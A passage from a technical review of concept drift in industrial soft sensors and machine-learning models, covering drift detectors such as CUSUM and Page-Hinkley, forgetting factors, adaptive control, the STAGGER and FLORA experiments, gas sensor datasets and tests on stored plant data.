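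Some of these blind spots are harmless. An earlier paper, Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, scores each case by how well y fits the true P(y|x). In a simulation with two correlated variables, moving their means from (0, 0) to (2, 2) drove the evidence of change above 10²⁵⁵. Moving them much further, to (20, 10), produced no evidence at all, because that shift left P(y|x) intact. The predictions also stayed valid, so a soft sensor would have needed no repair. (*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation* cites this result as if P(y|x) had changed and P(x) had not, which is the wrong way round.)

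### Guarantees without labels

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless prove that a monitor without labels can detect failing models. They avoid the impossibility by assuming that certain things have stayed the same.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models to detect harmful shifts. Many different models can fit the training data about equally well. If they disagree more on new inputs than they did on the old ones, the training data are no longer enough to show which model is right, and the monitor raises an alarm. A reactor running hotter than it did in the training data would trigger the alarm, because a straight line and a curve that agree at the old temperatures diverge at the new ones. An ageing catalyst would not trigger it if the reactor stayed at the old temperatures, because the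 inputs would look the same while their relation to the output changed. The proof linking disagreement to real error assumes that this relation is the same in training and in service. Even when it is, Nguyen and colleagues identify harmful shifts for which the detection rate is at most of the same order as the false-alarm rate.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor for models that keep adapting to unlabelled data. Such models sometimes collapse to near-zero accuracy without any outward sign. The monitor uses the model's uncertainty as a substitute for its error, and its limit on false alarms holds if uncertainty separates large errors from small ones about as well after deployment as before. When only P(y|x) changes, however, nothing causes the uncertainty to change, so the monitor raises no alarm as the error grows.

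These assumptions can fail in practice. The central theorem in *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, requires a condition that held on none of the ten benchmarks where the paper estimated it. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives a limit for methods that adapt to a contaminated stream of unlabelled data. In the worst case, such a method can keep at most α/(π + α(1 − π)) of the detection power it would have with full knowledge, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and π is the contaminated share of the stream. With α at 5 percent and π at 10 percent, that is 34 percent. A method that keeps more must give up its false-alarm guarantee in another case that looks identical without labels.

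*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses classical statistical process control, the family of methods that includes T². By the argument above, this approach can detect a change in P(y|x) only if the inputs also change.

### CUSUM and its descendants

A laboratory result supplies the missing value of y. Once engineers have a sequence of errors, they can use a test that E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

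Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the latest error (the laboratory value minus the estimate) in units of its normal standard deviation. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary scatter from accumulating. The test raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. A second total does the same for errors in the other direction.

Suppose the laboratory analyses one sample a day, the error grows by 0.02 standard deviations a day, the allowance k is 0.5 and the threshold h is 5. Without noise, the error doesn't exceed the allowance until after day 25, so the total stays at zero. The total then grows by 0.02 on day 26, 0.04 on day 27, and so on. After n such days it has reached 0.01·n(n + 1), which first exceeds 5 when n is 22. The alarm therefore comes on day 47, when the error is 0.94 standard deviations. A rule that raises an alarm only when a single error reaches three standard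 deviations would take until day 150.

Noise makes the timing of the alarm less predictable and tends to make it earlier, because the floor at zero discards runs of negative errors but not positive ones. With these settings and no drift, the one-sided test gives a false alarm about once every 930 samples, or two and a half years of daily sampling. Sampling only once a week delays the alarm until day 84, when the error has grown to 1.68 standard deviations.

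Routine bias updates can keep the test from detecting drift. If the software fully corrects the offset after every laboratory result, the drift adds only 0.02 to the next day's error. That is far below the allowance, so the drift does not build up in the test's running total. Engineers therefore have to run the test on the errors of the uncorrected formula or on the correction.

CUSUM also requires a known normal level for the error. The Page-Hinkley test, which descends from it, uses the running mean of the errors so far:

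mₜ = Σ (zᵢ − z̄ᵢ − δ), summed up to time t

It raises an alarm when mₜ exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. Subtracting the lowest value has the same effect as the floor at zero, and δ is the allowance. Using the running mean is convenient for a new model with no history, but a slow drift also raises that mean, which hides part of the drift. With δ at 0.5, λ at 5 and the same ramp, the alarm comes on day 49 if the plant had a year of stable errors before the drift, and on day 83 if monitoring begins on the same day as the drift.

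Machine learning adopted Page-Hinkley as a drift detector by feeding it a stream of a classifier's errors. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, tested it alongside several other detectors on synthetic streams of 20,000 cases. At its default settings, Page-Hinkley took between 90 and 690 cases to detect a change. That is quick for a website, but at one laboratory result a day it would take between three months and almost two years. When Oda raised the threshold until false alarms disappeared, the test missed every change in one of the two families of streams where P(y|x) changed. Late labels add to the delay. When labels arrived 1,000 cases late, Oda's own method detected the change after 2,300 cases instead of 1,300.

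A monitor can make better use of a few labels by combining them with plentiful unlabelled data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to guess the missing labels and computes the monitored model's average error against those guesses. It then uses the true labels to estimate how far the guesses bias the result, and subtracts that bias. The guarantee against false alarms holds however bad the guesses are, as long as some true labels arrive in every round. After a change in P(y|x), however, the guesses may also be out of date, so the change has to be detected from the few true labels.

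Their alarm also depends on the average error since monitoring began, so it can be slow in a plant that has run well for a long time. Suppose the error rate has been normal for 300 rounds and then rises by 20 percentage points, and the tolerance is 5 points. Even with perfect knowledge of the error rate, the average exceeds the tolerance only after another 100 rounds. CUSUM avoids this delay because its floor at zero prevents past good performance from offsetting a new problem.

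Small changes remain hard to detect even with labels. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5 percent shift in P(y|x) only 11.3 percent of the time. When final outcomes are slow to arrive, partial ones may help. Sanderink's stock-ranking model forecasts returns over 20 days. A CUSUM on returns from part of that period separated good from bad conditions with a score of 0.796, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That result comes from simulated trading on historical prices of at most 100 companies.

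### What an alarm means

Hinder and colleagues formally define drift as statistical dependence between the data and the time of observation, a definition restated in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026). By this definition, a plant whose cooling water temperature follows the seasons is always drifting. Whether a test detects the drift depends on the periods it compares. Comparing January with July gives an alarm, but comparing January with the next January may not. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) concludes that an alarm shows at best that the chosen time windows appear to differ, and that a gain in accuracy after an alarm does not prove that the detector found real drift.

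Some methods detect the boundaries between periods. Cao, Ji and colleagues, in *Adaptive Process Monitoring for Multimode Industrial Processes through Machine Learning*, apply a Bayesian method to a refinery's cracking unit. After each new observation, the method updates the probability that the current operating mode began one step ago, two steps ago, and so on, and it signals a change when it becomes likely enough that a new mode has just begun. This suits a switch of feedstock, but a slow decline within one mode has no clear starting point. To handle slow declines, Cao and colleagues retrain the model when its prediction error stays above a threshold for long enough.

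### Stale model, laboratory error or plant fault

Even when an alarm correctly detects a change in the model's errors, an engineer needs to know the cause before deciding what to do. The model may be out of date, the laboratory may have made a mistake, or something in the plant may have broken. Updating the model is appropriate only in the first case. Updating after a laboratory mistake makes an accurate model wrong, and updating during a fault, such as a faulty thermometer, makes the model wrong once the fault is repaired.

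Chen, Castillo and colleagues (2015), in *Soft Sensor Model Maintenance*, assign an indicator and a response to each case:

| Cause of the large error | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in the laboratory analysis | none that works | not considered |
| Normal operation, but the relation between variables has drifted | model mismatch index | update the model |
| Abnormal condition in the plant | T² and SPE | do not update; deal with the fault |

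The mismatch index comes from a Kalman filter that runs alongside the soft sensor. The filter re-estimates the model's coefficients after every laboratory result, allowing for noise, and the index measures how far these estimates have moved from the coefficients the soft sensor is using. The method updates the model only when the index has exceeded its limit several times in a row and T² and SPE are both normal. On a record from a process with three distillation columns, it made 10 updates over 750 laboratory samples. Between about the 140th and 160th samples, it made no updates because T² and SPE were high as well as the mismatch index.

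That episode is weak evidence for the rule, because T² and SPE, which blocked the update, are also the evidence that the plant was abnormal. A new feedstock or a controller compensating for a worn catalyst can push them past their limits too. The rule would then block an update just when the model needs one, until somebody recalibrates the limits. It also does not protect against laboratory mistakes, since Chen and colleagues assume the reference measurements are correct. Waiting for several high values in a row reduces the risk from an isolated mistake, but an analyser with a steady bias looks the same as a drifted process.

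Oda's method addresses a related question, whether P(x) or P(y|x) has changed. Let Z record whether a case comes from an older or a more recent window. The information that the data carry about Z then splits into two parts:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

The first part measures the change in the inputs. The second is zero if P(y|x) has not changed, however far the inputs have moved. When the two windows barely overlap, the method marks them as not comparable, because no data exist to check whether the old relation still holds. Ordinary error detectors cannot distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in P(y|x). In Oda's tests, detectors set to give no false alarms on stable streams still raised alarms when only P(x) had changed. Retraining after a pure input shift used 2,000 labels and improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Collecting that many labels at one a day would take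 more than five years.

### Noise against lag

Once engineers decide to update a model, they have to choose how fast old data should lose influence. The simplest case is the offset of a soft sensor. Let xₜ be the gap between the laboratory value and the uncorrected formula, and let the correction be an exponentially weighted mean with forgetting factor L:

mₜ = L·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − L)·xₜ

This is a bias update that moves the correction by a fraction 1 − L of the remaining gap each time. It makes mₜ a weighted sum of past gaps, where the gap from j samples ago has weight (1 − L)·Lʲ.

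If each laboratory value has independent noise with standard deviation s, the variance of the correction is s² times the sum of the squared weights:

s²·(1 − L)²·(1 + L² + L⁴ + …) = s²·(1 − L)²/(1 − L²) = s²·(1 − L)/(1 + L)

A larger L therefore averages out more noise. Now suppose that the true gap also grows by d per sample. The past gaps in the mean are on average L/(1 − L) samples old, and the correction has to serve until the next sample, which adds one more. The lag is

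d·(L/(1 − L) + 1) = d/(1 − L)

so a larger L makes the correction later. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag.

| L | Noise | Lag | Combined error | Samples to halve the error after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 69 |

The table uses s = 1 and d = 0.01, for which the best L is close to 0.93. At L = 0.5 the correction mostly follows laboratory noise, and at L = 0.99 it lags the drift by one standard deviation. Any L from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a combined error within 8 percent of the minimum, so a moderate mistake in choosing L adds little error.

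The best value of L depends on the ratio of drift to noise. For slow drift, 1 − L should be roughly (2d/s)^(2/3), so drift that is eight times as fast needs a correction step about four times as large. But a plant seldom drifts at only one speed. With an L that suits slow catalyst decay, the correction takes ten samples to remove half of the jump that follows regeneration. One solution is to use a slow correction most of the time and restart it when a detector such as CUSUM finds a sudden change.

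### How good control deprives a model of information

When a model has several coefficients, the data may also lack the information needed to estimate them all. Control engineers require persistent excitation, meaning that the inputs keep varying in enough independent ways to identify the model. Formally, if x is the vector of inputs, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ x·xᵀ, summed over every window of a given length, must stay above some fixed positive number. A good controller reduces this variation by keeping the plant steady.

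In a simple example with invented numbers, y is the deviation of a product from its target and u is the controller's move:

yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·uₜ

The process follows yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜ + b·uₜ with true values a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and the controller sets uₜ = −K·yₜ with K = 1. Substituting gives yₜ₊₁ = (a − b)·yₜ = 0.4·yₜ. Only the difference a − b can be determined from the record, so a model with a = 0.41 and b = 0.01 fits it as perfectly as one with the true values.

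An adaptive controller re-estimates a and b as it runs and uses them to choose K. To keep the deviation shrinking by the same factor, it sets K = (a − 0.4)/b. Both models give K = 1, so the estimates can move from the first to the second without any visible effect. If a little noise then raises the estimate of a from 0.41 to 0.45, the controller computes K = 0.05/0.01 = 5. In the real plant the factor becomes 0.9 − 0.5·5 = −1.6, so each deviation is 1.6 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction.

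The swings end because they supply the data needed to estimate a and b correctly. With K at 5, the data give a − 5b = −1.6, and combining this with the earlier equation gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The controller recovers, the plant becomes quiet, and the estimates start to wander again. Control engineers call these episodes bursting, and they are a good reason to distrust controllers that tune themselves. Brian Anderson traced them to a lack of persistent excitation in a 1985 paper, *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*.

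Forgetting old data makes bursting more likely. With L at 0.93, a measurement from 100 samples ago has 0.07 percent of the weight of the latest one. If the inputs have hardly varied since then, the estimator has in effect replaced informative data with data that fit many models. Engineers can suspend updating during such periods, or forget old data only in the directions where new data have arrived. They can also add small test moves to the controller's output, though this somewhat reduces product quality.

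Drift detectors in a closed loop can need excitation too. Zhai and Shardt's index of plant-model mismatch assumes a persistently excited target signal, which a plant that holds one target for months would not provide. In their simulated reactor, the alarm also depended on the bias update used to correct the soft sensor. The alarm came about 800 seconds after the model became wrong, but when the bias update was reduced to 70 percent of its strength, the same mismatch no longer set off the alarm at that time.

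### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies a related problem in machine learning, in which a model's predictions influence the outcomes they predict. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the travel time on a road, and each extra minute in the forecast shortens the actual time by half a minute because some drivers avoid the road. If the forecast is θ minutes, the actual time is 40 − 0.5·θ minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes leads to a trip of 30. If the model is retrained so that each forecast equals the last actual time, the next trips take 25, 27.5 and 26.25 minutes, and the forecasts settle at about 26.7. If each extra forecast minute shortened the trip by more than one minute, the swings would grow instead.

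Perdomo and colleagues call the settling point performatively stable, because retraining on the data that the model produces gives the same model back. They prove that repeated retraining converges to such a point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β measures how strongly the loss gradient responds to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. A stable model is not necessarily the best one, because a different model might produce data that are easier to predict.

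When a soft sensor's bias updates move its own controller, the resulting swings are an example of the same process. In both theories, the deployed model helps determine its next training data, so it can fit those data and still be wrong about what would happen under a different policy. In the control example, a model with b = 0.01 passes every test on the data from K = 1 but fails badly at K = 5.

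For a linear model with squared error averaged over the data, γ is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of x·xᵀ. Persistent excitation keeps this eigenvalue above zero. When a controller makes the inputs move together, γ falls to zero and the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution of data. In an ageing plant, however, the same soft sensor and controller produce different data each month. The plant also responds with a delay, so the latest data may partly reflect a model that engineers have already replaced.

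## Experiments in which the drift is planted or known

When a detector raises an alarm in a working plant, engineers seldom know when the change began, so they can't say how late the alarm was. Some researchers avoid this by causing the change themselves, in a toy problem or a simulated plant. Others record a real instrument while they control what it measures.

Stored records can be useless for testing how a program handles drift, because they may not contain any. In *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), Widmer and Kubat report testing their learning program FLORA3 on a well-known set of medical data that a colleague had suggested might contain drift. They found no noticeable drift, and FLORA3 did worse than a program that ignored the order of the cases. They drew their evidence from artificial data instead.

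### The STAGGER concepts

The best-known invented world consists of toy blocks. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, used it to test their program STAGGER. The blocks vary in size, colour and shape, and each of these has three possible values, so there are 27 kinds of block. STAGGER receives one block at a time, predicts whether it belongs to a certain category, and then gets the right answer. The definition of the category changes twice without warning:

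1. small and red
2. green or circular
3. medium or large

P(y|x) changes, since the same block can belong to the category under one definition and not under the next. The first and second definitions disagree on 16 of the 27 kinds of block, the second and third on 13, and the third and first on 21. A program that has learned one definition perfectly will therefore misclassify about half or more of the kinds after a change.

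STAGGER keeps a list of descriptions, such as "red" or "small and red", and gives each of them two weights:

LS = P(fits | in the category) / P(fits | not in the category)

LN = P(does not fit | in the category) / P(does not fit | not in the category)

To classify a block, STAGGER starts from the overall odds of belonging to the category, then multiplies them by LS for every description that fits the block and by LN for every one that doesn't. After a mistake, it tries new descriptions by combining or negating old ones. If a combined description later performs worse than when it joined the list, STAGGER restores the simpler descriptions it was built from. Accuracy fell immediately after each change of definition and then recovered, and each time STAGGER ended up rating the correct definition highest on its list.

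STAGGER recovered considerably more slowly when Schlimmer and Granger trained it on each definition for more than four times as long. Its weights come from counts of past cases, so more new evidence is needed to outweigh a longer record. Schlimmer and Granger intended this, because animals are also slower to give up what they have learned after long training. In a soft sensor it would be a defect, since the model would adapt most slowly in a plant that had run steadily for years.

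STAGGER also handles errors in one direction better than errors in both. A leaking rain gauge makes errors in one direction, since it sometimes reads too low but never too high. The program still learned an accurate description when Schlimmer and Granger gave random labels to all the blocks in the category and correct labels to all the others, but its accuracy dropped severely when they gave random labels to both groups. In a second paper, their *Beyond incremental processing* (1986), the program revises its descriptions when the type of error changes, but not in response to more errors of the same type. By this rule, if a laboratory analyser started to err in a new direction, the program would treat the new errors as drift.

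### How FLORA3 stores old descriptions and recalls them

Widmer and Kubat (1994), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, used the same three definitions to test whether a program can benefit when an old context returns. Theory offered little help with the large, sudden changes they had in mind. Helmbold and Long, whom they cite, studied very small changes that may come with every example, and found that for two classes of problem, halving the permitted error cuts the fastest drift any program could follow to about a quarter.

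The program FLORA2 fits a set of rules to a window of recent examples and adjusts the window's size as it goes. If accuracy over the latest predictions is below 70 percent and falling, or the rules have become long for the number of examples they cover, it discards the oldest fifth of the window. It keeps the window the same size if the rules are accurate and concise, and otherwise lets it grow. Shrinking the window after a change removes examples that contradict the concept's new definition.

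FLORA3 adds a store of old rules to FLORA2:

1. When the current rules are accurate and concise, it saves a copy, unless the store already has the same rules.
2. When a drop in accuracy or an increase in complexity makes the window shrink, it searches the store for rules that agree with the latest example. Among these, it picks the set with the best ratio of positive to negative matches in the window.
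3. It goes through the window again with the old rules as a starting point, adapts them to the examples there, and deletes any rule that no example supports.
4. It replaces the current rules if the adapted old ones are more concise.

The third step suits a plant well because, after an imperfect catalyst regeneration, the old model is slightly wrong but still a much better starting point than no model.

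In the main experiment, the three definitions cycled three times, with 40 examples in each period and 360 in total. Widmer and Kubat averaged ten runs and compared FLORA3 with FLORA2, which has to learn a returning definition from scratch. From the fourth period, when the first definition came back, FLORA3 recovered faster in almost every period. They plot this gain as curves but do not give an average.

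The store also caused errors. When the third definition first appeared, FLORA3 did worse than FLORA2 because it sometimes retrieved an old definition that did not apply. In the 1993 version of the experiment, FLORA3 did far worse than FLORA2 on the third definition in 2 of the 10 runs. It had stored overly general rules when that definition first appeared, and reusing them caused errors when the definition returned. The program is also not given the number of definitions, and it usually stored between four and seven sets of rules for the three. A plant with a library of old models could have the same problem if software saved a model during a transition, so engineers should test a model before they store it.

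The experiment also gives the programs far more labels than most plants have. A program with a perfect record has to make 7 mistakes in its last 20 predictions before its accuracy falls below 70 percent. If a plant gets one laboratory result a day, those mistakes would take at least a week to accumulate, though the test for long rules might act sooner. At that rate, each definition would last 40 days, and the whole experiment would take almost a year.

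### Slow changes, blurred borders and wrong labels

In another test, Widmer and Kubat had FLORA2 follow a new definition that gradually replaced the old one over 50, 100 or 200 examples, with both in use in the meantime. They compare this to a measuring device that at first fails only occasionally. FLORA2 usually regained high accuracy soon after the replacement was complete, but it detected sudden changes more easily. This is gradual drift in the strict sense, so the test provides little evidence about incremental drift such as the ageing of a catalyst.

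Another test more closely resembles ageing. The examples had six yes-or-no attributes, and the program had to switch from the definition "any of the first three" to "any of the last three", which changes the answer in 14 of the 64 possible cases. Widmer and Kubat also tried an intermediate definition that replaced only one of the three attributes, which changes the answer in 8 cases. The program recovered faster from smaller changes. However, a change in two steps is still much more abrupt than that of a catalyst that loses a little activity every day.

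To test FLORA3, Widmer and Kubat invented a planet with six kingdoms arranged in a circle, each with different rules for which containers hold food. The program travelled around the circle twice. Near a border it could meet containers from either side, and it sometimes crossed back and forth before moving on. When returning to a kingdom, FLORA3 again did markedly better than FLORA2, although both learned more slowly than in the blocks world and did not always reach full accuracy. The published plot shows only one run.

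Wrong labels were a bigger problem. FLORA3 stops using a rule as soon as one example contradicts it, so a single wrong label can make it drop a good rule. FLORA4 keeps a rule while its accuracy is better than the overall frequency of the class it predicts, comparing the two with 80 percent confidence intervals. Widmer and Kubat tested both programs with random labels on 20 percent of the examples. Half of the random labels are right by chance, so about 10 percent of all labels were wrong. FLORA4 reacted to changes slightly later than FLORA3, but then overtook it and reached roughly the accuracy that the noise allowed. Engineers face the same trade-off between noise and lag when they choose a forgetting factor.

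Other researchers went on using the three block definitions for years. *The AQ Methods for Concept Drift* surveys one group's results on them since the mid-1990s. Dynamic weighted majority with decision trees performed best overall. This method lets several models vote and reduces the weight of those that make mistakes. A shared test makes methods easy to compare, but researchers who use the same 27 kinds of block for years may end up with methods that suit those blocks particularly well.

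### Gas sensors recorded for three years

In the blocks world, researchers change the definition themselves. A physical experiment can instead control the quantity being measured and let the instrument age. *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (Vergara and colleagues, 2012) describes such an experiment, in which one array of 16 metal-oxide sensors measured six volatile organic compounds over three years. The sensors' electrical resistance changes when gas reacts at their surface, and a classifier identifies the gas from the pattern across the array.

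Vergara and colleagues used the same sensor array and gas delivery system throughout, under tightly controlled conditions. They knew which gas was present because they had supplied it, so their labels are much more reliable than most laboratory results in a plant. If a known gas produces a different pattern two years later, the instrument has probably drifted. The data are divided into ten chronological batches, the first covering months 1 and 2, so researchers can train a classifier on an early batch and measure how its accuracy changes on later ones. Vergara and colleagues proposed using an ensemble of classifiers to keep identifying the gases as the sensors drift.

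Even with perfect labels, the order of the measurements can spoil an experiment. Suppose a sensor's baseline, its reading in clean air, is 1 on day 1 and rises by one unit a day. The researchers record gas A on days 1 to 10 and gas B on days 11 to 20. The rule "gas B if the baseline is above 10.5" then identifies every trial correctly, although it uses no information about either gas. Testing on randomly held-out trials does not expose the error, because the rule works equally well on them. If the researchers present the gases in random order, the baseline no longer predicts the gas.

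*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler and colleagues, 2021) reports this fault in another well-known recording, made in a wind tunnel over 16 months. Both the baseline and the identity of the gas varied with time, so Dennler and colleagues could identify trials with a specific gas from the baseline alone, before the gas was released. When they used only the recordings least affected by drift and corrected the remaining drift as well as they could, classification was far less accurate than on the full dataset.

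At least 17 publications had used the wind-tunnel data to compare methods of classifying gases, and Dennler and colleagues conclude that the published results are probably far too optimistic. Their criticism does not cover the separate three-year recording by Vergara and colleagues. Anyone using that recording should still check how the gases are spread over time, because Vergara and colleagues grouped the months into batches partly to get enough measurements of each gas, which suggests that the original schedule was uneven.

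Plant records can also confound drift with a change in feedstock. If a refinery processed one crude oil while its catalyst was fresh and another after the catalyst had aged, a regression could attribute the effect of ageing to the second crude. Engineers usually can't randomize the order of deliveries, so to separate the two effects they need records of each crude being processed with both fresh and aged catalyst.

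### Simulated refineries and reactors

A process simulator lets researchers introduce a physical cause of drift and run the same process many times. In *Soft Sensor Design in Chemical Processes Using Statistical Learning Methods*, a master's thesis at Boğaziçi University, Urhan (2018) used simulators of a crude distillation unit in steady operation and a stirred reactor with controllers, whose state changed over time. Urhan also used records from a real distillation column.

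In the crude distillation unit, Urhan tested models both within and outside the range of their training data, with training sets of 225 and 50 cases. The tests outside the range show how well a fitted formula predicts under covariate shift. In the reactor, Urhan planted concept drift by changing a disturbance that the soft sensor could not measure (a hidden context). One scenario had no drift. In the others, the disturbance either jumped between levels or changed gradually, with slow and fast versions of each.

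The thesis compares two ways of handling many correlated readings. Partial least squares, long the standard method for soft sensors, compresses them into a few weighted sums that relate strongly to the output. A relevance vector machine, a probabilistic method, sets most of its coefficients to almost zero and keeps only those that help. It predicted better than partial least squares under both covariate shift and concept drift.

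Urhan then developed several adaptive versions. As in FLORA2, letting the window size vary improved the predictions of moving-window models. The best of these overall used an explicit test for drift to set the size. Combining moving-window and just-in-time models gave the most accurate predictions of all. These adaptive methods did better than conventional ones on both the simulated and the real data, which somewhat reduces the risk that Urhan had designed them to suit the planted drift.

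The relevance vector machine's advantage is less reliable when drift is fast. A later paper by Urhan and Alakent, *An Exploratory Analysis of Biased Learners in Soft-Sensing Frames*, compared the methods on one simulated reactor and data from five real plants. The relevance vector machine, or a similar method, Lasso, reduced the lowest error of adaptive partial least squares by up to about 5 to 10 percent. But with small windows, partial least squares did better than the relevance vector machine, which occasionally gave unstable predictions. Engineers need small windows when a plant changes quickly, so a method that performs best on average may fail when drift is fastest. Urhan and Alakent recommend Lasso as the better replacement and advise engineers to check the relevance vector machine before using it online.

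### Timing a recovery in three tanks

The timing of each event is known in Zhai and Shardt's three-tank simulation, where a recalculated controller made up for an outdated soft sensor. The mismatch grows steadily from 3,000 seconds until the alarm at about 7,000. (The printed formula for this growth would instead reduce the model's main matrix almost to zero at 3,000 seconds, so it probably lacks a "1 +".) The liquid level is back to normal at 7,180 seconds, and the method finds its final correction at 7,230. The performance index takes several hundred seconds longer than the level to return to normal.

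The experiment also compares two ways of calculating the correction. One uses the difference between the soft sensor's output and a prediction of that output. The other uses the plant's actual output, which contains random disturbances, and takes about 400 seconds longer to restore performance. This comparison would be less clean in a real plant, where the same fault would not occur twice under identical conditions.

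The size of the mismatch at the time of the alarm, 25 percent, is much more informative than the 4,000 seconds between the start of the mismatch and the alarm, because that delay depends on how fast Zhai and Shardt made the mismatch grow. If it had grown a tenth as fast and the alarm had still come at 25 percent, the delay would have been 40,000 seconds. Engineers can combine the size of the mismatch with the speed of drift in their own plant to estimate the delay there.

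Zhai and Shardt also describe the planted change as a change in the soft sensor's equations, while the tanks stay the same. This can test whether a new controller compensates for a wrong model, but not whether it compensates for worn equipment, which may be unable to deliver its old performance at any setting. For example, a heater that has lost capacity can't reach its old temperature even if the controller turns it up.

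### Several causes at once, wrong labels and operators

These experiments mostly change one thing at a time, so their designers can tell what caused an error. In a plant, two changes can mask each other. In the earlier reactor, the soft sensor predicts 86.5 percent conversion at 623 kelvin. If the catalyst's activity falls to 0.9 while the thermometer drifts until it reads 3.4 kelvin too low, the controller keeps the reading at 623, so the real temperature rises to 626.4 kelvin. The higher temperature exactly offsets the loss of activity, and laboratory results agree with the soft sensor throughout.

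When a technician replaces the thermometer, the controller cools the reactor to a true 623 kelvin, and conversion drops to 83.5 percent. The records show a sudden error of 3 points on the day of the repair, even though the new thermometer is correct and the catalyst had been decaying for months. Someone testing a drift detector on these records would mark the start of the drift on the wrong day. Researchers could plant both changes in a simulator, but they would have to choose how to combine them, and a detector that handles one combination might fail on another.

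The labels in these experiments are also better than those in a plant. STAGGER and FLORA receive a label right after each prediction. When researchers add wrong labels, each error is independent of the last, unlike the errors of a laboratory analyser with a steady bias.

FLORA's predictions have no effect on which block comes next. In the three-tank simulation, a controller does act on the soft sensor's output, but no operator intervenes. In a plant, an operator who doubts an estimate may ask for a second sample, choose a more cautious temperature or switch the controller to manual, and any of these actions changes the data the model receives afterwards. To simulate such decisions realistically, researchers would need records of what operators do when they stop trusting a soft sensor.

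## Tests on stored plant data: forgetting, remembering and correcting

A working plant's archive contains combinations of drift, noisy labels and operator decisions that are hard to reproduce in a simulator. Researchers test adaptation methods by replaying such archives. They give the model the stored readings in their original order, record each estimate, and then reveal the laboratory value, which the model can use to adapt before the next estimate. A replay seldom shows how late a method reacted, but it shows which of several methods would have had the smallest average error on the same history.

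Kadlec and colleagues sort adaptive soft sensors into moving windows, recursive methods and ensembles. The bias update is simpler than any of these. Just-in-time models instead keep the archive itself and fit a new formula for every estimate.

### Correcting the offset

A bias update changes only the formula's constant, so it corrects a shift in the y-values but not a change in slope. In the earlier reactor, when the catalyst's activity has fallen to 0.7, a full update at 623 kelvin lowers the estimate by 11.1 points, to the true conversion of 75.3 percent. If the operators then raise the temperature to 635 kelvin, the corrected estimate is 94.3 − 11.1 = 83.2 percent, which is 3.3 points below the true conversion of 86.5 percent.

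For a straight-line formula with slope b, a full bias update amounts to

ŷ = y₀ + b·(x − x₀)

where y₀ is the last laboratory value and x₀ is the reading at the time of that sample. A time-difference model makes its predictions in the same way, though engineers fit its slope to changes in the data. The ratings in Funatsu's slides for time-difference models, good for shifts at any speed and poor for changes of slope, should therefore apply to bias updates as well. So should a warning from Okada, Kaneko and Funatsu (2012), in *Development of a model selection method*, that a time-difference model does not function well in process conditions that nobody has observed before. The slope b comes from old conditions, and a new offset does nothing to check it.

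A full bias update also copies any error in the laboratory value into every estimate until the next sample. Kano and Ogawa write in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* that engineers usually assume the soft sensor is at fault when it disagrees with an analyser, but that a blocked sampling line can make the analyser wrong.

### Moving windows and forgetting factors

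A moving-window model can follow a change of slope because the software refits every coefficient to the latest n labelled cases whenever a new laboratory value arrives. It suits incremental drift that is slow compared with the time it takes to fill the window. Saptoro (2014), in *State of the Art in the Development of Adaptive Soft Sensors*, notes that the window size is hard to choose and that the software has to store all the data in the window.

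Recursive methods avoid the storage by keeping a summary of the old model instead of the old cases. A common one is recursive partial least squares, which works on batches of data:

1. Fit a partial least squares model to the new batch alone.
2. Multiply the summary of the old model by a forgetting factor λ.
3. Stack the two summaries and fit a combined model to them.

Because fitting minimises squared errors, multiplying the old summary by λ reduces its weight to λ². With λ at 0.5, the previous batch has a quarter of the newest batch's weight, and the batch before that has a sixteenth. The newest batch then accounts for three quarters of the total weight.

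Bakirov, Gabrys and Fay (2016), in *Multiple Adaptive Mechanisms for Data-driven Soft Sensors*, tested this method and several others on three data sets supplied by the chemical company Evonik:

- Catalyst: 5,867 samples from one year of a reactor's operation. The target is the activity of the catalyst.
- Oxidizer: 2,820 samples from a unit that burns off waste gas. The target is the concentration of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust.
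- Drier: 1,219 samples from almost seven months. The target is a laboratory measurement of the humidity left in the product.

The models made estimates for a whole batch before receiving its labels. The table gives the mean absolute error for the smallest batches that Bakirov and colleagues tried, which were 50 samples for the catalyst and the drier and 30 for the oxidizer.

| Data used for fitting | Catalyst | Oxidizer | Drier (millionths) |
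|---|---|---|---|
| First batch only, never updated | 0.310 | 0.675 | 768 |
| All batches, equal weight | 0.138 | 0.602 | 9.0 |
| All batches, with forgetting | 0.023 | 0.464 | 30.4 |
| Latest batch only | 0.024 | 0.459 | 58.6 |

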